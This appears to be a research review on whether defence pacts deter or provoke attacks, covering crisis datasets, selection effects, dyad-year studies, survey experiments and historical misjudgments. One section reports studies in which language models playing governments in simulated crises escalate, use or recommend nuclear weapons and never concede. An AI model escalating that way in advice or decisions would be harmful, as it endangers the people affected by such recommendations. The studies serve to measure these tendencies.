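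## Statistical evidence on defence pacts, attacks and escalation

Governments sign defence pacts mainly to prevent attacks, so the number of allies that end up fighting is a poor measure of whether pacts work. To measure deterrence, some researchers study crises in which an outside power threatened the challenger, and ask whether the challenger backed down. Others compare pairs of states year by year, including the many years in which nothing happened, and ask whether challengers avoid attacking states that have allies. The two kinds of study reach different conclusions about alliances, largely because they start from different sets of cases.

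### Threats made during a crisis

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) collected 54 attempts at immediate extended deterrence between 1900 and 1980. In each case a challenger threatened a target and an outside power answered with a threat of its own. They counted deterrence as successful if the challenger then held back. Requiring a threat from the outside power excludes some famous failures. For example, the set omits North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because the United States had made no overt threat beforehand on the South's behalf.

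An outside power's threats worked more often when it had close economic and political ties to the target and when the local balance of forces favoured the defending side. Military alliances, nuclear weapons and the outside power's firmness in earlier crises made no consistent difference. When deterrence failed, however, outside powers were more willing to fight for allies and for targets of greater military value. No other factor was associated with their willingness to fight.

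*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) analysed 58 crises and found that challengers backed down in 34 of them, or nearly 60%. Deterrence was more likely to succeed if the outside power could deny the challenger a quick and decisive victory. It also helped if the outside power matched the challenger's military moves without exceeding them, and if its diplomacy was firm but left room for compromise.

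Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history and rejected most of the cases, accepting only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence. They counted at most two of those as successes, and neither lasted more than a few months. They argue that leaders under strong pressure to make a challenge ignore or misread the threats they receive.

Huth and Russett defined deterrence in the same way as Lebow and Stein but required different evidence. Huth and Russett included a case if someone in the challenger's leadership was at least considering force and there was visible evidence of this, such as a public statement or a troop movement. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted historical evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the outside power seriously intended to defend. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein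 had no consistent rules for judging such evidence.

### Determined and opportunistic challengers

Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that better coding would not have settled this disagreement. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the factors that determine which cases a researcher observes also influence their outcomes. Challengers decide whether to start a crisis based partly on how likely they think the outside power is to fight.

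Some challengers are opportunists, who hope for an easy gain and will retreat if they meet resistance. Others want the prize enough to risk a war. Backing down in public embarrasses a leader, so opportunists avoid targets that are likely to be protected, while determined challengers may go ahead anyway. As a result, the more credible the protection looks before the crisis, the larger the share of its challengers who are determined, and the less likely they are to back down when the outside power repeats its threat.

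An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 targets have a defence pact and another 100 do not, and an outside power threatens to intervene in every crisis in both groups. Opportunistic challengers back down, while determined ones attack.

| | 100 targets without a pact | 100 targets with a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis and back down | 40 | 5 |
| Determined challengers who start a crisis and attack | 20 | 10 |
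| Total crises | 60 | 15 |
| Share of crises that end in an attack | 33% | 67% |
| Share of all targets attacked | 20% | 10% |

The pacts halve the number of attacks. But a researcher who had data on only the 75 crises would find that threats failed twice as often when there was a pact, and might conclude that pacts were useless or even dangerous.

Lebow and Stein kept only the cases with serious threats on both sides, which selected the crises with the most determined challengers. The low success rate they found is what Fearon would expect even if every leader behaved rationally. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should still work better, but the crises with the most credible threats are also the hardest ones.

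When Germany used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela in 1903, its diplomats thought the United States was very unlikely to resist. President Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration, although it had little reason to think he would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor privately thought Russia was about as likely to fight as to stay out, but he still backed Austria against Serbia. Russia's mobilisation was a much more convincing threat than Roosevelt's fleet, but it failed to make Germany back down because Germany had already accepted the risk of Russia fighting.

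*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) reanalysed the 58 crises in an earlier statistical test. If challengers select themselves in this way, any tie that makes the outside power more willing to fight should be associated with failed threats during a crisis, provided the challenger knew of the tie beforehand. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

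| Tie between outside power and target | Correlation with the outside power fighting after deterrence failed (24 cases) | Correlation with deterrence succeeding (58 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Military alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographical closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied to the target | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign reverses for every tie except trade. Arms supplies also fit this pattern, but with the signs swapped, since outside powers that had sent more weapons were less likely to fight and their threats were more likely to work. However, none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant in a sample of 58. The negative effect of alliances becomes significant only when Fearon controls for other features of the crisis. Huth and Russett had also reported a negative estimate for alliances in 1984 and briefly suggested a selection effect,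 so the prediction was not new.

Threats succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises in which a major power confronted a minor one, compared with 16 of the other 38. The minor powers probably knew that their opponent was stronger before it threatened them. Fearon suggests that weak states challenge a strong one only over something it may not care about. Iraq, for example, threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Such challengers are testing the strong state's interest, and they retreat when it responds.

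The same pattern appears with nuclear weapons. After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed outside powers worked in 12 of 15 crises, and threats by other outside powers worked in 2 of 9. Yet a nuclear threat could have been what persuaded the challenger to retreat in at most two crises. The outside power shared a border with the target in only one of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with five of the nine others. Challengers seem to have avoided whatever mattered most to nuclear powers, which left mainly distant disputes where a firm response was enough.

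Later researchers tried to fix problems with the crisis data. Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as an outcome halfway between success and failure. Signorino and Tarar used their game as the statistical model, so that the challenger's decision depends on how it expects the outside power to respond. They found that alliances did influence the decisions of both the challenger and the outside power, as did the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, arms transfers, trade and types of government. This is a better way to study choices within a crisis, but the data still cover only cases where general deterrence had already failed.

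### Whether disputes start at all

To find attacks that pacts prevented, researchers need data on years without a challenge. The usual unit is the directed dyad-year, which consists of one potential challenger, one potential target and one year. Each pair of states appears twice a year, so 1989 has one entry with Iraq as the potential challenger of Kuwait and another with the roles reversed. For each entry, the researcher records whether the challenger started a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of military force) and whether anyone had promised to help the target against that challenger.

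Almost all of these entries are peaceful. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, uses 169,916 directed dyad-years, limited to pairs that share a border or include at least one major power. Even in this selection, crises occurred in only 651 entries, about 0.4%. A pact that cuts such a small risk by a fifth changes it very little in absolute terms, so researchers need a great many observations to detect the effect.

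The best-known early study, Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), covers 1816 to 1944 and separates treaties by what they promise. According to Benson's summary in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), defensive promises were associated with fewer disputes, while promises of neutrality and offensive promises, which commit a state to help a partner that attacks, were associated with more.

These results fit the bargaining model. A defensive promise raises r, the probability of intervention. A promise to stay neutral lowers it, because the challenger can then expect a possible defender to stay out. An offensive promise brings in an outside power on the challenger's side.

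Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis to 2000 in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011). They found that a relevant defence pact reduced a target's predicted probability of being attacked by 20%, according to Campbell's *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019).

Johnson and Leeds counted only "relevant" defence pacts. They left out secret treaties, which cannot deter a challenger that does not know about them. If only one partner had promised help, they counted the pact only for the state that would receive it. They ignored pacts whose terms excluded the challenger, and they counted treaties made for a particular war only against states on the other side of that war.

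Williams's textbook chapter *Alliances and War* gives an example that does not use such rules. It covers 1816 to 2014 and records only whether the target had any defensive ally other than the challenger. There was no statistically significant difference in the likelihood of armed confrontation between targets with such allies and targets without them. Challengers with defensive allies of their own were no more likely to start a confrontation, so the example does not support the worry about moral hazard. Williams thinks the crude measure of alliances probably explains these results. For example, an American treaty that applies only in the Pacific gives no protection in a European dispute, and counting it as if it did would hide any real effect.

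### Which promises deter

Benson's own analysis, which covers 1816 to 2000, examines the wording of treaties in more detail. It divides alliances by whether they aim to change or protect the status quo, and by what has to happen before a partner must fight.

| What the partners promise | Who might start the conflict | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Help in any war, even one a partner starts | A member of the alliance | Conflict 249% more likely |
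| Help only if an adversary refuses a stated demand | A member of the alliance | No clear relationship |
| Help if an adversary attacks | An outsider | Conflict 18% less likely |
| Help that may begin before an adversary attacks | An outsider | Violent conflict can become more likely |
| Help that a partner may decide not to give | An outsider | No deterrent effect |

The 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy belongs in the first row because it obliged each to support the other with all its forces in any war, whoever began it. Only about a tenth of the alliances are of this kind. An Anglo-French agreement of 1832 belongs in the second row because it threatened the Netherlands with force unless Dutch troops left Belgian territory, and the Dutch could avoid a war by leaving.

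Earlier research had counted both agreements simply as offensive, along with an 1856 treaty in which Austria, Britain and France promised to preserve the settlement of the Crimean War. Benson notes that these three agreements made up 39% of the offensive alliance entries before 1945 but accounted for 60% of the conflicts begun by states with offensive commitments. States covered by them therefore started conflicts at more than twice the rate of states with other offensive commitments. Findings about offensive alliances in general may mainly reflect the effects of a few treaties.

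The 249% figure almost certainly overstates the effect of the treaties themselves, because governments that already intend to attack someone have the most reason to sign an open-ended promise of support, as Germany did in May 1939. The same problem affects treaties that allow pre-emptive action. Britain signed a pact promising to help Poland if Germany clearly menaced Polish independence, and Germany invaded a week later, but this sequence doesn't show that the pact caused the invasion.

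The modest 18% reduction is easier to believe, partly because threatened states seek allies, which would normally make pacts look less effective than they are. Much of what these pacts prevent is non-violent, such as threats and shows of force. Protection against violence is clearest for minor powers with a major-power ally that has promised to respond to an attack.

The last row bears on the case for strategic ambiguity. The 1954 American treaty with Taiwan committed each side to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", a phrase that leaves room for Congress to refuse and appears in many other American treaties. The finding suggests that vague promises may deter less than advocates of ambiguity hope. But it is far from conclusive, because outside powers tend to choose vague terms when they do not trust a partner to behave cautiously, and those partners may have been in more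 dangerous disputes to begin with.

### Whether pacts provoke

An older line of research treats alliances as a step towards war. Vasquez argued in 1993 that a single alliance might calm a dispute but often leads the other side to form its own. Both sides then have larger forces and are less sure what the other will do.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argued in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015) that defence pacts provoke conflict, using a different research design from Johnson and Leeds. Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017) that their own result survived many of their critics' changes. One change did make an important difference, but they thought it was the wrong way to measure deterrence, though it may suit a test of the steps-to-war theory.

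They added that the two theories may be compatible. For example, a pact could make an attack on its members less likely this year but also push a rival into a counter-alliance that makes the region more dangerous ten years later. A study that compares similar targets in the same year would pick up the first effect and largely miss the second.

Morrow reanalysed the data from both sides of this debate in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017). Using a formal model, he concluded that both sides had included cases that could not distinguish provocation from deterrence. With these cases removed, the evidence suggested that alliances provoke only when the disputants have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have such a history.

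This could explain why careful researchers reached opposite answers. When a state faces an old rival, a defence pact adds protection against a danger everyone already recognises, whereas a new pact may be the first clear sign of hostility between states with no recent quarrel. But a state without an old enemy has little reason to seek a pact unless it sees a new threat coming, and that threat could account for both the pact and the dispute. Morrow's result is therefore stronger evidence that pacts deter established rivals than that they provoke new ones.

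### States that seek allies because they expect trouble

This difficulty affects every comparison between allied and unallied targets. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states. Without an effective pact, the target faces a 5% annual risk of attack in 100 dangerous pairs and a 0.5% risk in the other 900. The table compares a case where threatened states are the most eager to find allies with one where outside powers avoid risky partners.

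| | Threatened states seek allies | Outside powers avoid risky partners |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of a pact | Cuts the risk by 20% | None |
| Pacts in the 100 dangerous pairs | 60 | 10 |
| Pacts in the 900 safer pairs | 180 | 270 |
| Yearly risk for targets with a pact | 1.30% | 0.66% |
| Yearly risk for targets without a pact | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Apparent effect of a pact | Raises the risk by 76% | Cuts the risk by 38% |

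Statistical comparisons can make defence pacts appear to provoke attacks when they actually deter them, or appear to deter attacks when they have no effect. Researchers can control for measurable risk factors such as distance, relative power and past disputes, but they cannot directly measure whether a hostile government intends to attack. The target may have a good idea of that intention and seek allies because of it.

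Campbell tries to solve the problem by modelling both decisions together. One equation predicts whether the target has a relevant defence pact, and the other predicts whether the challenger starts a dispute. The model allows unobserved factors to influence both. To separate the effect of the pact from the effect of the hidden threat, it needs a variable that makes pacts more or less common and affects attacks only through them.

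Campbell uses the target's infant mortality rate and the change in that rate from the year before, reasoning that a government under pressure to improve public services may save on defence by relying on an ally. The method works only if infant mortality has no other connection with being attacked, once the model accounts for income, recent civil war and relative power. This is a demanding assumption, since high infant mortality often goes with a weak state, and a weak state may attract challengers because its army is badly run or its government is unpopular.

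In Campbell's main model, a defence pact lowers the probability of a dispute by 0.016, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.053 to a rise of 0.016. Campbell concludes that alliances neither deter nor provoke, and contrasts this 1.6% reduction with the 20% reduction that Johnson and Leeds found.

That comparison mixes two scales. The 20% is a proportion of the original risk, while 0.016 is a difference between two probabilities, or 1.6 percentage points. If the original risk is 0.5% a year, a 20% cut lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. The interval easily includes a cut of that size, but it also includes a rise that would make attacks more than four times as likely. The effect is therefore hard to estimate once the model allows for hidden threats, and the result does not establish that it is zero.

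Campbell also argues that the new model predicts disputes better than the older one, by 57% on a standard measure when tested on data not used to fit it. But the new model also uses different control variables, so the improvement may not come from its treatment of alliances, and a model can predict well even if its causal estimates are wrong. Campbell also tried 19 assumptions about how the hidden influences on pacts and disputes are related. Only one produced a deterrent effect, and the rest showed no effect or provocation. This is a reason to doubt the 20% figure, though all 19 versions depend on infant mortality in the same way.

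Researchers still disagree, and Choi tried again to resolve the question in 2025. *Alliances and War* recommends asking when alliances deter instead of whether they do. Pacts could protect some targets and provoke attacks on others even if their average effect is near zero.

Lee, Huygens and Mitchell (2025), in *Do birds of a feather deter better?*, compare states that have defensive allies and find that those with culturally similar allies were less likely to become targets of disputes or wars between 1816 and 2011. They argue that such allies share norms that help them settle quarrels among themselves, which makes their commitments more credible. The benefit appears in alliances of democracies, such as NATO, and of autocracies, such as the Arab League. It is greatest for targets that are not democracies.

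Comparing only allied states with one another avoids having to explain why some states have no allies, but it still leaves unexplained why states have the particular allies they do. Culturally similar states are often neighbours, and a state surrounded by friendly neighbours may face fewer challengers regardless of its treaties. The Arab League's record of broken promises also makes it an awkward example of credibility, although that record covers only cases in which deterrence had already failed.

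### What targets do once challenged

Johnson and Wolford tested their argument that targets, as well as challengers, respond to doubts about an ally. In the running example, a target that thinks help is 90% likely will concede no more than 0.53 of the prize, while one that thinks it is 20% likely will concede up to 0.74. Doubts should therefore lead to more challenges but less escalation, if targets know at least as much about their allies as challengers do.

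Johnson and Wolford judged an ally's unreliability by recent changes in its military strength, because both disputants could see these changes before the dispute and Leeds had linked them to broken promises. An ally that has become much stronger may no longer need its partner, and one that has become much weaker may no longer be able to help. In data from 1816 to 2000, the alliances that looked unreliable by this measure were the most likely to face disputes, and those disputes were the least likely to escalate.

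This is good evidence against the idea that even doubtful alliances make their members reckless. It is weaker evidence about the target's motives, because Fearon's selection effect would produce the same pattern. Those disputes would escalate even if the target behaved as it would have alone, because only determined challengers take on a reliable alliance. The measure also mixes an ally's reliability with its usefulness. A target whose ally has lost half its army has reason to concede even if it is certain the ally will come.

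A target may also concede because its ally tells it to, as in the model by Fang, Johnson and Leeds. They tested this statistically on militarised disputes and, according to Hwang, found restraint in alliances between partners of unequal strength. Hwang examined crises instead, because many militarised disputes never become serious enough to need a response. A crisis in these data involves a threat to a state's basic values, little time to react and a high chance of fighting. Hwang asked whether a state with a major-power ally was less likely to threaten or use force as its main response.

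Hwang's simplest analysis covered 792 state responses to crises between 1918 and 2016. States with defence pacts were less likely to respond militarily, but having a major power as the ally made no further statistically significant difference. A further reduction did appear in a model that also estimated which pairs of states got into crises. When Hwang combined the two kinds of alliance into one scale, a defence pact reduced the predicted probability of a military response by 11% to 12%, and a major-power ally reduced it by a further 13% to 21%, depending on the model.

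There is no strong reason to prefer the more complicated model. It is meant to correct for selection into crises, but the term that measures this selection was not statistically significant. The two analyses also used somewhat different crises, so part of the difference in their results may have nothing to do with selection. The data include every state that experienced a crisis, whether challenger or target, so they do not isolate concessions by targets.

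When Hwang divided the data by period, the extra restraint appeared only between 1946 and 1990. During the Cold War, a state that quarrelled with its superpower ally could turn only to the opposing bloc. In the model by Fang, Johnson and Leeds, states in that position follow their ally's advice. After 1990, a state's own strength relative to its opponent's better predicted whether it would respond with force.

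Individual allies have still restrained their partners since then. After North Korea fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong Island in November 2010, South Korea prepared a massive retaliation, and the United States persuaded it to moderate its response. South Korea depends on American protection about as heavily as many allies did during the Cold War, so its case may not show how other states now respond when a major-power ally asks them to hold back.

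## Experiments with citizens and language models

States such as South Korea rely on a powerful ally because they face a dangerous enemy, so their behaviour in a crisis reflects both the danger and the alliance. An experiment can separate the two by randomly choosing which participants read that a threatened country has an ally. The two groups should then be about equally hawkish and equally worried about the attacker. Any large difference in their answers must come from what they read. Because researchers cannot randomly assign allies to governments, they experiment on citizens and, more recently, on language models.

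### Voters in the outside power

Most survey experiments on alliances question citizens of the country that would have to intervene. Their answers can help researchers estimate the intervention probability, r, but not how the disputants would respond to it.

Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, provided the first experimental evidence that an alliance makes voters more willing to defend a victim of aggression. The effect on Americans was large, especially when intervention would be costly, the United States had little at stake and the victim was not a democracy. A government has the most reason to break its promise in those cases, so voters may help to tie its hands, as in Fearon's model.

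Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023) report a larger experiment, on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, in *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war*. They described a Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden and randomly varied whether the victim belonged to NATO. Membership made voters in every country more willing to fight. The effect was larger for Bosnia and Georgia, because most respondents would have defended Finland and Sweden anyway. A treaty therefore adds most to r when the outside power's voters would otherwise stay out.

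A participant who reads about a treaty may also assume that the victim is a democracy or an important trading partner, and favour intervention for that reason. To guard against this, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf independently varied whether the victim of a fictional invasion was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether the participant's country had high or low stakes, and whether intervention would be costly. They gave the resulting 16 versions of the story to nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants rated their support for sending troops on a five-point scale.

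Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* found that an alliance treaty raised support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil. Voters can be willing to fight even where a treaty adds little support. Chinese and Indian participants were relatively supportive of intervention even when the victim was not an ally, whereas Russians were reluctant under any condition. A treaty that raised support from 30% to 50% would have a larger effect than one that raised it from 60% to 65%, but its promise would have less public backing.

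In an experiment by Onderco and Tago in Japan and Czechia, participants were more willing to use force for a friendly country if it was nearby, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication*. Likewise, outside powers in the crisis data were more likely to fight for targets close to them.

Leaders can weaken a treaty's influence on voters. In two survey experiments with American adults, support for intervention fell significantly when the president and opposition leaders agreed that the alliance did not legally require sending troops. This legal argument persuaded more people than an appeal to the national interest. A vaguely worded treaty makes the argument easier to use, so targets have a reason to want precise terms.

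Voters may also help restrain the target. In an experiment with just over 1,500 Americans, reading about an ally's uncooperative behaviour increased demands to reduce American commitments. A target that knows this has a reason to avoid offending the American public.

Musgrave and Ward tested whether the deaths of American soldiers at a tripwire would make the public more willing to fight. Surveys on this question have given mixed results. Comparing two attacks on the same ally that differ only in whether American soldiers die isolates the effect of the deaths. Comparing an attack on a garrisoned ally with an attack on a country that has neither a treaty nor a garrison would wrongly attribute the treaty's effect to the soldiers.

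None of these experiments measures r, because citizens do not decide whether to go to war. If 60% of voters favour intervention, the chance of intervention could be close to zero or close to one, depending on what the government wants and how much it fears the voters. Participants also know that their answers will not send anyone into battle.

### Citizens of the target and the challenger

Testing for emboldenment requires varying the help that people in the protected country expect. *Does the US Really Embolden its Allies?* (2025), a survey experiment in Japan, examines whether American signals of commitment lead an ally to take a more aggressive posture in its own disputes. Japan is a suitable case because it disputes the Senkaku Islands with China, and the United States says its treaty with Japan covers them.

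Many participants in any such experiment in Japan already expect American help, so reassuring them may change their answers very little, even if losing that help would change them a great deal. If reassurance did increase support for a hard line, China might moderate its demands in response, as in the neutrality result.

National Affairs' *Trigger warning* describes a survey experiment in Poland and Germany in which Blankenship compared how American signals of support and threats of abandonment affected support for higher military spending. The experiment did not measure how hard an ally's citizens would bargain with an enemy.

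Some evidence also comes from the challenger's side. Aksoy and colleagues found that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine increased support in China for military action against Taiwan, but not among Chinese citizens who had learned of Western military aid to Ukraine. The bargaining model predicts this if people treat the aid as a sign of what outsiders would do for Taiwan. However, participants may instead have concluded that wars of conquest are harder than they look, regardless of who helps the defender. The finding also may not apply to China's leaders, who would make the decision and already knew about the aid.

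### Language models in simulated crises

Survey participants usually answer a few questions about a single moment in a dispute. Researchers can have language models play both sides of a whole crisis, then rerun it under different conditions.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models act as the governments of invented nations, a design that later studies followed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains that the team scored escalation over time to compare models across crises. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

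In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and players did not have to do what they had announced.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents escalated a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 to that level. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

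Payne suggests that the models' training may make them unwilling to concede, or that they may think any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation, because whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. There was no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting, so the game did not test whether the models would have accepted one.

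Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit, winning six of eight, but lost all four of its open-ended games. An experiment on intervention would therefore need to keep the time limit the same in every condition, especially if help takes time to arrive.

One of Payne's scenarios concerned the credibility of an alliance. When GPT-5.2 played it against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, whereas a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. The allies appeared only in the scenario's narrative, since the game had two players and nobody else could join the fight. Payne lists extended deterrence and crises with more than two parties as subjects for future work.

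Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play a whole crisis. They gave each model 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

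Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions, so an independent 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of the games. The rest of the gap could come from opponents that escalate in return, Payne's rules, or differences between the models.

Jensen and colleagues left current alliances out of their scenarios so they could put different countries in the same situation. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that the language of the prompt can also matter, and that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in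 Japanese instead of English.

Of these experiments, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closest to including an outside power. It simulated the dispute over Greenland, with eight models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The United States was the challenger, and NATO could support Denmark. But NATO took part in every game, so the results cannot show how the other players would have behaved if they had expected no help from it.

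Adl and Williams varied Russia's role. They expected the dispute to get worse if Russia benefited from division within NATO, but escalatory actions fell from 22.2% to 16.1% of the total when it did. They suggest that Russia's visible troublemaking encouraged the other players to show restraint. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

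All of these figures warrant caution. Adl and Williams checked the 2,572 English-language games and found that 317 were the output of a mock program instead of a real model. They could not classify another 70. The number of observations in their main analysis implies that they kept these games in.

Chupilkin's experiment, in which a third potential attacker made war more common, also tested communication. Letting two agents send each other public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%, even though the messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs. Language models may therefore respond to a non-binding promise of help. Chupilkin lists alliance commitments among the subjects that similar experiments could explore.

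### An experiment that would vary expected help

None of these experiments with language models varied the probability that an outsider would help one side, and no published study appears to have done so. A new experiment could adapt the neutrality example, with two models playing the challenger and the target. It would keep the example's odds and costs, including a cost of war that only the target knows.

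The researchers would randomly assign what each language model is told about outside help. Some would be told that the target will fight alone, and others that help is 50% likely. Each would also be told that its opponent had received the same message. The table shows what risk-neutral disputants would do under the bargaining model's assumptions.

| Who reads that help is 50% likely | Challenger's demand | Risk of war |
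|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 37.5% |
| Both | 0.70 | 37.5% |
| Only the target | 0.85 | 75% |
| Only the challenger | 0.70 | 0% |

If only the target expects help, it becomes bolder and the challenger does not adjust. If only the challenger expects help, it lowers its demand and the target accepts. Comparing the four conditions would show how strongly the models respond in each role and whether the two responses cancel out when both expect help.

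About 25 games in each condition would usually be enough to tell a 37.5% risk of war from a 75% risk. Testing neutrality would take many more games, because it predicts no difference. Reliably detecting a rise from 37.5% to 45% would take about 670 games in each condition, compared with the 80 that Chupilkin ran.

Further versions could describe the outside power as an ally, a court, a regulator or another AI agent while keeping the probability of help at 50%. The bargaining model predicts the same behaviour in each case, so any difference would come from the label. Another version could let the challenger leave the target alone, to test whether expected help prevents challenges as well as changing demands. Paid volunteers could play the same games to show whether language models respond to expected help as people do.

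A model that behaves sensibly in such a game may act differently when the stakes are real. It may recognise the game as fiction, or copy the bargaining described in its training data instead of bargaining as it would with its owner's money. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving chatbots control of nuclear missiles, but that chatbots already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form people will use, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour.

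## Historical cases of misjudged intervention

Governments that go to war often leave records of what they expected an outside power to do. In 1914, twice in 1950, and in 1990, leaders used force with at least some hope that a particular outside power would stay out, but it intervened. Such a mistake can lead a challenger into a war it would otherwise have avoided. It can also leave the disputants with such different estimates of r that no settlement satisfies both.

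### When disagreement rules out a settlement

In the running example, suppose the challenger puts r at 0.1 and the target puts it at 0.9. The challenger thinks it would win with probability 0.67, so war is worth 0.57 to it and it will accept no less. The target thinks the challenger would win with probability 0.43, so it will concede at most 0.53, which leaves no share of the prize that both would accept.

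The range still runs from 0.6 − 0.3r to 0.8 − 0.3r, but the challenger's estimate of r now sets the bottom and the target's estimate sets the top. The range disappears when:

0.3 × (target's r − challenger's r) > 0.2

The outside power's help would reduce the challenger's chance of winning by 0.3, and the total cost of fighting is 0.2, so the two disputants' estimates of r must differ by more than two thirds.

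| Challenger's estimate of r | Target's estimate of r | Challenger wants at least | Target concedes at most | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.53 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Disagreement about intervention eliminates the range of settlements both sides would accept only if the target expects more help than the challenger thinks it will get. If the challenger expects intervention and the target does not, as in the last row, both sides are pessimistic and settling is easier.

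The stronger the outside power, the smaller the disagreement about r needed to close the bargaining range. If its help would cut the challenger's chance of winning by only 0.15, even a difference of 1, the largest possible, would not outweigh the costs of war. If its help would cut that chance from 0.7 to 0.1, a difference of just over one third would be enough.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. He listed seven factors that shape those estimates, including how each side expects outside nations to behave. If the two sides disagree about what an outside nation will do, that nation can contribute to a war before it acts. Blainey also thought it was pointless to assign blame for a war, since a war needs the consent of at least two nations. A review published by the Hoover Institution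 describes this as the only unpersuasive part of the book. The objection is fair, because even when a target refuses a demand in the hope of rescue, the other side made the demand.

*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) counts misperceptions of third states' capabilities and intentions among those most relevant to war. According to a 2021 summary of the article, Levy thought the three errors most likely to cause war through miscalculation were military overconfidence, underestimating the costs of war, and underestimating the likelihood of foreign intervention.

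### Why the disagreement can last

Blainey blamed mutual optimism on national moods that had little basis in fact. Fearon objected that this does not explain how rational leaders could disagree, since each should consider what the other may know, and both could gain by sharing what they know.

When a treaty is secret, the target may know that its ally has promised to fight, while the challenger has no reason to expect it. The target could reveal the treaty, but its ally may have insisted on secrecy, and the challenger may not believe the claim because a target with no treaty would gain from pretending to have one.

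*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub, 2016) uses secret alliances to test Blainey's idea that mutual optimism leads to war. Bas and Schub argue that bargaining can fail when a state's secret capabilities make it stronger than its opponent expects. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict. Secret alliances suit this test because researchers can now read treaties that the opponent could not see at the time. But governments may sign secret treaties because they already expect a war, in which case secrecy and conflict would go together even if secrecy did not make war more likely.

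The danger is greatest when both disputants have secret allies. Suppose the target's ally would cut the challenger's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4, and the challenger's ally would raise it from 0.7 to 0.8. If each side knows only about its own ally, their estimates differ by 0.4, twice the total cost of war.

Vague public statements, as under strategic ambiguity, may not help disputants judge whether an outside power will intervene, because each can interpret them as it hopes. An undecided power has no decision to reveal, even if it wants to be honest. A power that has decided to fight may want the challenger to underestimate it so that it can attack by surprise.

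If a target refuses a demand that it could not safely refuse alone, the challenger has some reason, though often a weak one, to suspect that help is coming. Debs (2020) explains why in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*. A state may be willing to fight because it expects to win, or because it cares enough about the dispute to fight at poor odds, and its opponent cannot tell which.

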